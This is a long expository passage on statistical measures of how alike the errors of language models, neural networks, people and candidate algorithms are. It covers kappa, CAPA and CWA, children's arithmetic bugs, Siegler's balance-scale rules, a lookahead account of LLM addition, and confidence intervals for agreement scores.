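Which row is appropriate depends on what the researcher wants to know. If P and Q both say "dog" whenever they are unsure, misclassification agreement removes this habit from the score. That is sensible when the habit is only a response bias. But if the researcher suspects that P and Q share a strategy of calling any animal with a muzzle a dog, the correction removes the similarity the researcher was looking for.

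CAPA has the opposite weakness. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, because test writers choose some of them to be plausible. Two unrelated models that fall for the same plausible option will therefore have a higher CAPA. The effect can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to shared misconceptions, often produced by an attractive wrong option. A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

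The baseline for CWA accounts for tempting options directly, but if all the models in a study learned the same misconception from the same web pages, it also treats their shared error as chance. The score therefore shows only whether a pair is more alike than the other models are, and it depends on which models the researcher included. This could be a serious problem when comparing a network with a candidate algorithm, because if most networks in the study follow that algorithm, its characteristic mistakes will count as chance.

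The choice matters less for ranking pairs than for judging a single pair. On the eight benchmarks with fixed options, Tieman and Markou found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 between corrected CWA and CAPA, so the most similar pairs would be mostly the same under either score. But the sign of a small score can depend on the baseline, as with P and Q.

### Are language models' mistakes becoming more alike?

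Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer because those might share training data or be versions of each other. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on the two tests overall and on individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

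Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 0.60 for the 71 models, compared with 0.33 if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for random choices. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 2 points more. On the second, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

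Neither study rules out that the questions themselves cause the shared errors. Highly accurate models may make their few mistakes on questions with especially tempting wrong options, or on questions whose official answer is wrong, and so fail in the same way. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions produced more similar answers and found only a slight increase, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. However, a question can be hard without having one especially tempting wrong option. None of the measures Goel and colleagues compare estimates how tempting each wrong option is, and Kim and colleagues use random choice as their baseline.

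CAPA predicts how models behave outside the tests on which Goel and colleagues calculated it. They had nine models judge whether the free-text answers of 39 models were right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA (average correlation 0.84). This was partly because more accurate models deserve higher marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in the same family as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

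In a second experiment, a stronger model was trained on answers written by a weaker one. The stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had a low CAPA, presumably because the weaker model's answers then contained information that the stronger one lacked. The correlation between CAPA and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. These results suggest that CAPA reflects a real property of the models, but they do not show that models with a high CAPA use the same procedure.

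More recent models still share mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They wanted to know whether the way models write ordinary text predicts which pairs will fail together. To compare the models' writing, they collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, and compressed the replies in pairs. If a compression program needs little extra space to add a second text to a first, the two have patterns in common. They then removed the part of the result that they could predict from copies of the replies with the characters shuffled into random order.

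Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. Corrected CWA averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike, so even the latter shared more wrong answers than expected. This is fairly weak evidence that shared wrong answers reflect a more general similarity between models, because the correlation is small and depends on the shuffling step. Without that step, and controlling only for accuracy, pairs that wrote more differently shared slightly more wrong answers (correlation 0.101).

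### Why open numerical answers are useful

On multiple-choice questions, a system that guesses will often give the same wrong answer as another system. Questions with open numerical answers allow far more wrong answers, so for these Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA that treats accidental agreement on a wrong answer as impossible. Chance agreement is then the product of the two accuracies. If P and Q had answered 24 arithmetic problems with the same pattern of matches as before, chance agreement would be 0.25 instead of 0.333, and the score would rise from 0.13 to 0.22.

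This makes numerical answers well suited to comparing a network with a candidate algorithm. Suppose someone suspects that a network adds each column of digits correctly but forgets to carry. For 267 + 158, this procedure gives 315 instead of 425. If 315 were one of three wrong options in a multiple-choice question, a network that picked a wrong option at random would choose it a third of the time. Four such matches in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 81. A single match on an open question is stronger evidence than those four matches if the probability of reaching the predicted number by accident is only 1 in 100.

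The probability is not always so low, because numerical errors cluster too. *Close enough?* reports that language models' wrong sums tend to be off by one. A candidate algorithm that predicts an answer off by one will therefore match many networks that do not follow it. Researchers can check how common a mistake is by looking at other networks' answers to the same problems. A match on 315 would mean much less if half of those networks also answered 315, unless the goal was to learn whether they all add without carrying.

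## Third view: run the candidate algorithm and test what it predicts

The forgotten-carry example worked because someone had written down a faulty procedure and could calculate its answer to 267 + 158 before looking at the network's. According to the third view, every comparison should start with such a prediction. This tests a particular explanation of the network, whereas kappa, CAPA and CWA measure how similar two systems are without showing what either one does.

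### Faulty procedures in children's arithmetic

The approach comes from research on how children learn. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton explained pupils' subtraction mistakes as the result of correctly following slightly wrong procedures. They called the errors in these procedures bugs. A common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug answers 253 − 118 with 145 instead of 135, but gets 278 − 113 right because the larger digit is on top in every column.

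A report from the previous year, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, shows how such a diagnosis works. One pupil's answers to five additions fit a single bug:

| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1245 | 1345 |
| 989 + 52 | 1041 | 1141 |
| 66 + 887 | 953 | 1053 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |

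The pupil never drops a carry after using it. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is correct, but the pupil then adds the same 1 again to the hundreds and gets 13 instead of 12. A child who counts carries on the fingers could do this by forgetting to bend them back. The bug also explains the two correct answers, since 216 + 13 has no carry and 41 + 9 has no hundreds column where the pupil could add the carry again. Knowing the bug, the researchers could predict that the pupil would answer 1361 and 700 to two new problems.

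Another pupil's teacher saw no system in his errors for much of the school year. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit. In a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems. The same bug appeared in his multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote 4. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

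Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a strict standard for such a diagnosis. A bug must predict which problems the pupil gets wrong, and the digits of each wrong answer, across a whole test. Few accidental matches meet this standard, but taken literally it also rejects the correct diagnosis of a pupil who follows a faulty procedure on nineteen problems and makes a careless mistake on the twentieth. Brown and VanLehn call such mistakes slips, which are one kind of lapse.

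The computer programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY used this method to analyse the work of thousands of pupils. But according to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs of this type could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. A program might fail because the child is guessing or follows a procedure that is missing from the program's list. The child might also switch from one faulty procedure to another during the test, in which case no single procedure would fit all the answers.

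A list of candidates can also be too long, because someone who may invent any procedure can fit almost any set of answers. Brown and VanLehn therefore wanted a theory that would generate the bugs children really have and no others. They assumed that a child whose procedure lacks a step sometimes gets stuck, for example when trying to borrow from a zero, and then improvises a way to continue. If the theory generated a procedure that experts considered too absurd for any child, that counted against it. Researchers who study networks have no comparable catalogue, so they have to propose candidates themselves or use a program that infers them from the wrong answers.

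### Rules for a balance scale

Robert Siegler developed a related method, rule assessment, in *Three aspects of cognitive development* (1976). He showed children a balance scale with pegs at equal distances on both sides, put weights on some of the pegs, and asked which side would go down. He described four rules that children might use:

- Rule I: the side with more weights goes down, and equal weights balance.
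- Rule II: the same, but if the weights are equal, the side with its weights further out goes down.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance, and guess if one side has more weight and the other more distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

Each rule predicts its own pattern of right and wrong answers:

| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
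|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 weights on peg 3 | 2 weights on peg 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 3 | right | right | guess | right |
| 3 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| 4 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 2 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

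The most surprising prediction is in the third row, where children who understand more about the scale should do worse. Children who use Rule I get these problems right because the heavier side does go down. Children who use Rule III have learned that distance also matters, so they guess among the three possible answers and should be right only about a third of the time. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the Rule I children understood more.

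Researchers were still using the method decades later, when *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2002) applied it to how children move through a sequence of increasingly complex rules. But *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined the criticism that the method overlooks other rules that people use. Rule III is especially vulnerable to this criticism. Suppose a child adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them. With 5 weights on peg 1 on the left and 2 weights on peg 3 on the right, the sums are 6 and 5, so the child says that the left side goes down. The products are 5 and 6, so the right side does. This child is right on some conflict problems and wrong on others, as a guesser would be, even though the child follows a fixed rule. When a candidate that guesses fits a child's answers, the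 researcher may therefore just not have found the child's rule yet.

### Adding with a one-digit lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a candidate algorithm for addition in language models that also guesses on some items. A language model writes a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 correctly, it has to allow for a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that models allow only for the next column. Their candidate estimates the carry from that column alone:

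estimated carry = ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + m) / 10⌋, each with probability ½

Here t is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, m is the largest carry that column could receive, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. When adding two numbers, m is 1. The candidate algorithm adds the estimated carry to the digits of the current column and writes the last digit of the result.

In 147 + 293, the next column gives t = 4 + 9 = 13. Since ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋ are both 1, the carry is 1 whatever happens in the units, and the candidate writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, t = 4 + 5 = 9. Since ⌊9/10⌋ is 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ is 1, the candidate picks at random between 3 and 4 as the first digit. The correct sum is 402. If the candidate picks 3, it still gets the other two digits right and produces 302. With two numbers, the candidate has to guess only when the digits in the next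 column sum to nine.

The idea came from an experiment on what information is present inside the models while they write the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the digits of the answer from the internal activity of three models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, and for these two the classifiers' accuracy on the units digit was below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their accuracy on the tens digit was notably higher. Llama-3 writes three digits at once, and the classifiers could read all three.

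### Five kinds of carry

To test the candidate, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 additions with different carries. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right:

| Set | Example | Candidate | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2: carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
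| 3: carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 4: carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 5: no carry, but the tens add up to nine | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma had trouble only with sets 3 and 5, where the candidate algorithm has to guess. This is good evidence for part of the hypothesis. Set 5 is stronger evidence than set 3 because its problems contain no carries and look as easy as those in set 1, so a model that simply found carries difficult would get them right.

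The two models, however, were right much more often than a coin flip. On 100 problems, a coin flip would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the lowest score in sets 3 and 5 was 71%. A preference for one of the two guesses can't explain these scores either. A model that ignored the units and assumed a carry 77% of the time when the tens add up to nine would get 77% of set 3 right but only 23% of set 5. For any such model, the two percentages should add up to about 100, provided the sets are otherwise similar. They add up to 148 for Mistral and 167 for Gemma, so both models must have used some information about the units when they wrote the first digit. The classifiers may have missed this information because they tested for the exact units digit, whereas the model needs to determine only whether the units produce a carry.

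Llama-3 made no errors on sets 3 and 5, as expected of a model that writes all three digits together. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, which it writes in two groups of three. Accuracy on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first group, fell sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634. These sums correspond to set 3, but the experiment had none corresponding to set 5, so Llama-3 would give the same result if it ignored the units and tens and always assumed no carry when the hundreds add up to nine.

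The table compares the share of correct first digits in each set. The researchers never compared the candidate's answer with a model's answer to the same problem. In sets 1, 2 and 4 this makes little difference, because the candidate is always right and the models nearly always are. In sets 3 and 5, comparing wrong answers would be informative even though the candidate guesses, because it allows only one wrong first digit per problem. If a model follows the candidate and gets 147 + 255 wrong, it should answer 302, never 502. The published accuracies do not show which wrong digits the models gave.

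### The match with overall accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also compared the candidate with the models on 5,000 random additions of two three-digit numbers. The digits in a column can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the candidate has to guess at only one of them. They therefore calculated its expected accuracy on the first digit as

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

This was very close to most of the models' scores. Gemma got 97.1% of the first digits right without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%.

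But the calculation wrongly treats all 19 totals as equally common. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0). With random digits, 10 of 100 pairs add up to 9, so the expected accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. The researchers used only problems with three-digit answers, which raises that share only to about 10.1% if all such problems are equally likely.

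With 5,000 problems, chance typically moves a score of 95% by only about 0.3 percentage points. Three of the four scores are well above 95%, and Gemma's best score means fewer than half as many errors as the candidate should make. This agrees with the five sets, where both models did better than guessing. Only Mistral's 94.6% matches the corrected figure, which is odd because Mistral would have got about 97% of the random problems right if it had performed as it did on the five sets. Either the random problems caused it some difficulty that the five sets do not show, or the two groups of problems differ in some other way.

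The same correction applies to longer sums. With four numbers the carry can be as large as 3, so the candidate has to guess whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues again weighted all totals equally and predicted an accuracy of 87.8%. With random digits the last digit of the total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the candidate guesses 30% of the time and its accuracy is 85%. For k numbers, up to ten, the general formula is

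expected accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) / 20

Each additional number thus lowers the candidate's accuracy by five percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues report that the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma on the first digit fell roughly as predicted when the prompt included a solved example, but that the models did worse than the candidate when adding eight or more numbers. Falling accuracy is fairly weak evidence for this candidate, because almost any procedure with limited lookahead would get worse as the carries became larger and harder to predict.

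All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer without writing out their steps. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead. A model that can write out its steps does not need to look ahead, because it can add from right to left before giving the answer.

### The ceiling for a candidate that guesses

If the researcher runs the candidate once and calculates kappa between its item-by-item record and the network's, the score will be low even if the candidate is exactly right.

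Suppose a network really does follow the one-digit lookahead, and that a share q of the items forces a coin flip. On all other items it is right. The researcher runs the same procedure independently, so that its coin flips are different. Each of the two is right on a share 1 − q/2 of the items. They agree on all the items without a coin flip and on half of the others, which gives:

observed agreement = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

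chance agreement = (1 − q/2)² + (q/2)² = 1 − q + q²/2

kappa = (q/2 − q²/2) / (q − q²/2) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

For random two-number additions, q is 0.1 and kappa is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. Out of 1,000 problems, the two runs are on average both right on 925, both wrong on 25, and split on the remaining 50. No better candidate could raise this score, because the candidate is already the true procedure. Kappa stays below 0.5 however rare the coin flips are. It is lowest on the problems where the candidate makes its most distinctive prediction, which are those where the tens add up to nine. If the researcher tests only these problems, q is 1 and kappa is 0.

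Counting identical wrong answers has a similar limit. The two runs are both wrong on a quarter of the coin-flip items, and at least one is wrong on three quarters. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, because only one wrong first digit is possible. CWA, the share of identical wrong answers among pairs with at least one error, can therefore reach only one third.

The low ceiling matters because a wrong candidate may score almost as high as the true procedure. Consider a rival procedure that never carries when the next column adds up to nine. It always answers 302 instead of 402 to 147 + 255, and always gets 256 + 142 right. With random digits, 45 of every 100 such problems have a carry from the units, so the rival is wrong on 4.5% of all items. The network still flips a coin, so it is wrong on half of these. Observed agreement is 0.95, chance agreement is 0.9095, and kappa is 0.45.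 The true procedure scores 0.47, a difference too small to tell the two apart with a realistic number of items.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

The solution is to use the candidate's probabilities and leave out its coin flips. For each item, the researcher works out how likely the candidate is to give the right answer, and then checks how probable the network's actual results were according to the candidate. A common way to do this is to add up the logarithms:

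cost = − Σ ln(probability the candidate gave to the network's result)

The log loss on an item is close to 0 when the candidate gave a high probability to what the network did, 0.69 when it gave a probability of one half, and large when it gave a probability near 0. The candidate needs some allowance for lapses, because a single slip to which it gave a probability of 0 would make the total loss infinite. The strict standard for children's bugs has this problem.

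The table compares three candidate algorithms for a network that follows the one-digit lookahead on 1,000 random additions. The first two allow for a lapse on 1% of the items where they make a definite prediction.

| Candidate | Average kappa with the network | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit lookahead | 0.47 | 78 |
| Never expects a carry after a nine | 0.45 | 240 |
| Right with probability 0.95 on every item | 0.00 | 199 |

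The lookahead procedure now has a clear lead over its rival, which makes confident wrong predictions on about 50 problems. The rival does worse even than the third candidate, which uses only the network's overall accuracy and assumes nothing about how it adds. Most of the loss of 78 comes from the 100 coin flips, which no candidate could predict if the network really made them at random. A loss is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others, so the researcher needs at least one serious rival and a baseline like the third candidate.

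The same calculation shows how far Mistral is from a fair coin. It got 148 of the 200 first digits in sets 3 and 5 right. A candidate that predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer for each digit has a total log loss of 139, and one that predicts 74% has a total of 115. Mistral's results are therefore more than 20 billion times as probable under the second candidate. That candidate has an advantage because its 74% was fitted to the same results, but fitting one number can't explain a gap this large.

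The coin flip is also suspect because Baeumel and colleagues set the models to choose their words with very little randomness, so a model would nearly always give the same answer to the same problem. Chance therefore explains little of why Mistral answers one nine-problem correctly and another wrongly. As with Siegler's Rule III, the coin flip stands for a rule that nobody has identified. If a researcher found a rule that predicted which of these problems Mistral gets wrong, its item-by-item error score would fall well below 115, while a score based on overall accuracy might not change.

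### Fitting accuracy curves

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also run a quantitative model against the results of language models, but they predict only how accuracy falls as a task becomes longer. They assume that a network carries out a correct procedure with slightly inaccurate attention. Small errors build up over the length of the task, and the network gives a wrong answer when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. If the error can point in d different directions and follows a normal distribution in each, the accuracy on tasks of length c is

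accuracy = γ(d/2, d / (2rc²)) / Γ(d/2)

Here r is the noise per step, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Both r and d are estimated from the data. For d = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is then 98% for length 50, 63% for length 100 and 22% for length 200, so it stays near perfect over a long range of lengths and then falls steeply.

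Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers and listing the moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts and three models that write out their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted nearly all the results well. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed on long sequences of moves even though the prompt contained a simple algorithm for finding each move. This makes it unlikely that the models failed because they could not find a method, which was one earlier explanation.

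The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition at all, and the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits and work through them in a fixed way. With this prompt, the formula fitted. This supports their explanation, but the new prompt also made the model write down every intermediate result, which could have made its errors more regular whichever algorithm it had used before.

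However, a good fit is weak evidence about the algorithm, because the formula gives every addition of two 100-digit numbers the same chance of success, whether it has no carries or one that passes through every column. Two networks with completely different procedures could therefore have the same curve. Even the assumptions about noise are hard to test this way. In one version, the errors at different steps tend to add up in the same direction, and in another they are independent and partly cancel out. Both fitted the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because it gave smaller values of d, which they could interpret as the number of plausible wrong answers at each step.

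The curves could still help set the allowance for lapses. If a network makes more random errors on longer problems, a fixed rate of 1% is unrealistic and would penalize a candidate algorithm too heavily on long sums for errors it doesn't claim to explain. A researcher could instead fit a curve to the problems where the candidate predicts no systematic errors, and take the lapse rate for each length from that curve. The candidate would then have to predict which of the remaining problems the network gets wrong more often than problems of the same length.

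## How far a kappa value can be trusted, and how many items it takes

In the lookahead example, the network had a kappa of 0.47 with the procedure it really followed and 0.45 with a rival procedure it did not follow. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such values. Some treat kappa as a direct measure of how alike two systems are, and rank networks by it. Others think it is too noisy for this, or still too dependent on accuracy.

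Geirhos and colleagues presented error consistency, measured by kappa, as a score that separates similarity from accuracy, but they acknowledge in their appendix that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Kappa did not rise or fall with accuracy in their simulations of systems with independent errors. When two systems share errors, however, their accuracies limit how high or low kappa can go.

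### Why unequal accuracies cap kappa

Suppose one system gets 95 of 100 items right and another gets 75. Even if all 5 errors of the better system are among the other's 25, the two disagree on the remaining 20 items. Observed agreement is then 0.80, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, and kappa is 0.075/0.275, or 0.27. No pair with these accuracies can score higher. If p₁ is the higher accuracy and p₂ the lower, the general limit is

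highest kappa = 2p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

For a system that gets 75% right, the limit depends on its partner as follows:

| Accuracy of the other system | Its errors in 100 items | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

In the last row exactly one system is perfect, so kappa is always 0. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined. Klein and colleagues prove this and note that the same holds if one system is wrong on every item.

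The table shows a gradual decline to this zero. A candidate algorithm that gets 99% of the items right will have a kappa of almost 0 with a network that gets 75% right, whichever items the network gets wrong.

Accuracy also limits how low kappa can go. The lowest possible value is −0.25 for two systems that each get 80% right, and −0.05 for two systems that each get 95% right. So two very accurate systems that never fail on the same item score almost the same as two whose errors are unrelated.

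Researchers often describe kappa values in words, which hides these limits. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, list three scales for doing so. The average kappa of 0.331 between two people on cue-conflict images is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's. Neither scale takes accuracies into account, so a kappa of 0.27 gets the same word whether the accuracies allow a maximum of 1 or of 0.27.

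### Kappa as a share of copied results

Klein and colleagues give kappa a more concrete meaning with a simple model. A second system copies a reference system's result on each item with probability c, and otherwise gets the item right or wrong independently. The copying stands for whatever makes real systems' results coincide, such as a shared method or shared training data.

If both systems have the same accuracy, kappa equals c. To see why, let e be the chance agreement. The systems agree on all the copied items and on a share e of the others, so

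observed agreement = c + (1 − c)e

kappa = (c + (1 − c)e − e) / (1 − e) = c

Two systems that each get 80 of 100 items right and share 16 errors have a kappa of 0.75. In the model, this means the second system copies 75 of the first system's results and works out the other 25 independently. Chance agreement is 0.68, so the two systems also agree on about 17 of those 25 items, for a total of 92.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is c multiplied by a correction factor f. For right/wrong records, with p₁ the accuracy of the reference and p₂ that of the system that copies, the factor is

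f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

The factor f can differ greatly depending on which system is the reference. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 75% and a kappa of 0.27, f is 0.35 and c is 0.79 if the better system is the reference. The weaker system then copies 79% of the better system's results and gets the remaining items wrong. If the weaker system is the reference, f is 1.36 and c is 0.20, so the better system copies 20% of the weaker system's results and gets the remaining items right. Both accounts produce the same pattern of errors, and for two networks, or a network and a person, there may be no good reason to prefer one. When a network is compared with a candidate algorithm, it is natural to treat the candidate as the reference, because it is a fixed procedure proposed as the source of the network's behaviour.

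The factor is exactly 1 when the reference gets half of the items right, however accurate the other system is. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing items on which the reference, usually a group of people, is right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of copied results for every network in the comparison. Otherwise, a network may look less human only because it is more accurate than people.

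This advice makes kappa easier to interpret but does not remove the cap. A network that gets 90% right can have a kappa of at most 0.20 with people who get 50% right, because if it copied more than a fifth of their results, it would get more than 10% wrong. A very accurate network will therefore still have a low kappa with people who make many more errors, and we can't tell from kappa alone whether it fails on the same items as they do.

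### Rescaled kappa and other coefficients

Cohen himself suggested dividing kappa by the highest value that the two accuracies allow, a step that according to Silveira and Siqueira researchers have largely forgotten. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, extends the idea to agreement below chance:

above chance: score = (observed − chance) / (highest possible − chance)

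below chance: score = (observed − chance) / (chance − lowest possible)

The score can reach −1 and 1 for almost any pair of accuracies, but it hides real differences. In one of Safak's examples, one rater puts 10% of the cases in category A and the other puts 90% there. They agree on only 20% of the cases but still score a perfect 1, because that is the most they could agree given those proportions. Safak describes the score as a measure of the intent to agree. He also quotes Cohen, who took the stricter view that when differing habits force two raters to disagree, "in short, it is disagreement".

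For a candidate algorithm, either view can be right. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the candidate gets 95 right and the network 75, and the network shares all of the candidate's errors. The network may follow the candidate but lapse on about a fifth of the items. A kappa of 0.27 then makes a correct candidate look poor, and the rescaled score of 1 is fairer. The copying probability of 0.79 is more useful than either, because it is the share of items on which the network did not lapse. But the network's 20 additional errors may instead come from a fault that the candidate lacks, such as mishandling zeros. They are then evidence against the candidate, which the rescaled score does not reflect. A researcher has to look at the 20 items to find out which explanation is right.

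Rescaling also magnifies noise. If the two systems share 4 errors instead of 5 in 100 items, kappa drops from 0.27 to 0.20, while the rescaled score drops from 1 to 0.73.

Some statisticians would replace kappa altogether. Silveira and Siqueira compared ten coefficients on all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases. They recommend G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, closely followed by a coefficient called AC1. They argue that a good coefficient must work on lopsided tables, because researchers who study raters hope that nearly all cases will be agreements.

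AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

Here p is the average of the two accuracies. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats all ratings as if they were random. Gwet instead assumes that raters are certain about some cases and flip a fair coin on others, so only agreement that involves a coin flip is accidental.

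Neither alternative suits the comparison of errors, as a few pairs of systems show:

| Accuracies and errors | Observed agreement | Kappa | Rescaled kappa | G | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90%, no errors shared | 0.80 | −0.11 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 90% and 90%, shared errors at chance level | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 90% and 90%, all errors shared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% and 50%, shared errors at chance level | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
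| 95% and 75%, all errors of the better system shared | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The first row adapts an example from *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023), with "right" and "wrong" replacing the two ratings. The two systems never fail on the same item, yet their AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke attribute this to the chance term 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two independent raters disagree. As accuracy moves away from 50%, independent systems agree more often but the term gets smaller, so AC1 rises when it should fall. G has a similar fault because it is observed agreement on a different scale.

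Gwet's assumption also fits raters better than error profiles, because a doctor may guess at random between "benign" and "malignant", whereas "right" and "wrong" are not labels that a system chooses between.

AC1's one real advantage is its stability. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which summarises the debate, cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But that stability is of little use if AC1 measures the wrong thing. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure if the subjects are all much alike. Items that nearly every system gets right pose the same problem, because they contain little information about how the systems differ, and a better coefficient can't add any.

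### Intervals, tests and planning

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a kappa value by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data already collected. For two systems and N items, the steps are:

1. Draw N items at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two systems' results on each item together.
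2. Calculate kappa for this new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The method becomes unreliable when a system makes very few errors. If it makes 3 errors in 100 items, about 5% of the new samples will contain none of them, and kappa is 0 in those samples whatever the other system does. Klein and colleagues found that this makes the estimates too low when there are few items and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

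They also found that the intervals are wide. For a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. A standard large-sample approximation gives the same figure. When both systems have accuracy p and kappa is 0.5, it is

width of the 95% interval ≈ 3.92 × √(3 / (16 N p(1 − p)))

The last column of the table gives the expected number of joint errors, the items that both systems get wrong.

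| Accuracy of both systems | Width at 400 items | Width at 1,000 items | Items needed for a width of 0.1 | Joint errors in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1,150 | 375 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1,540 | 156 |
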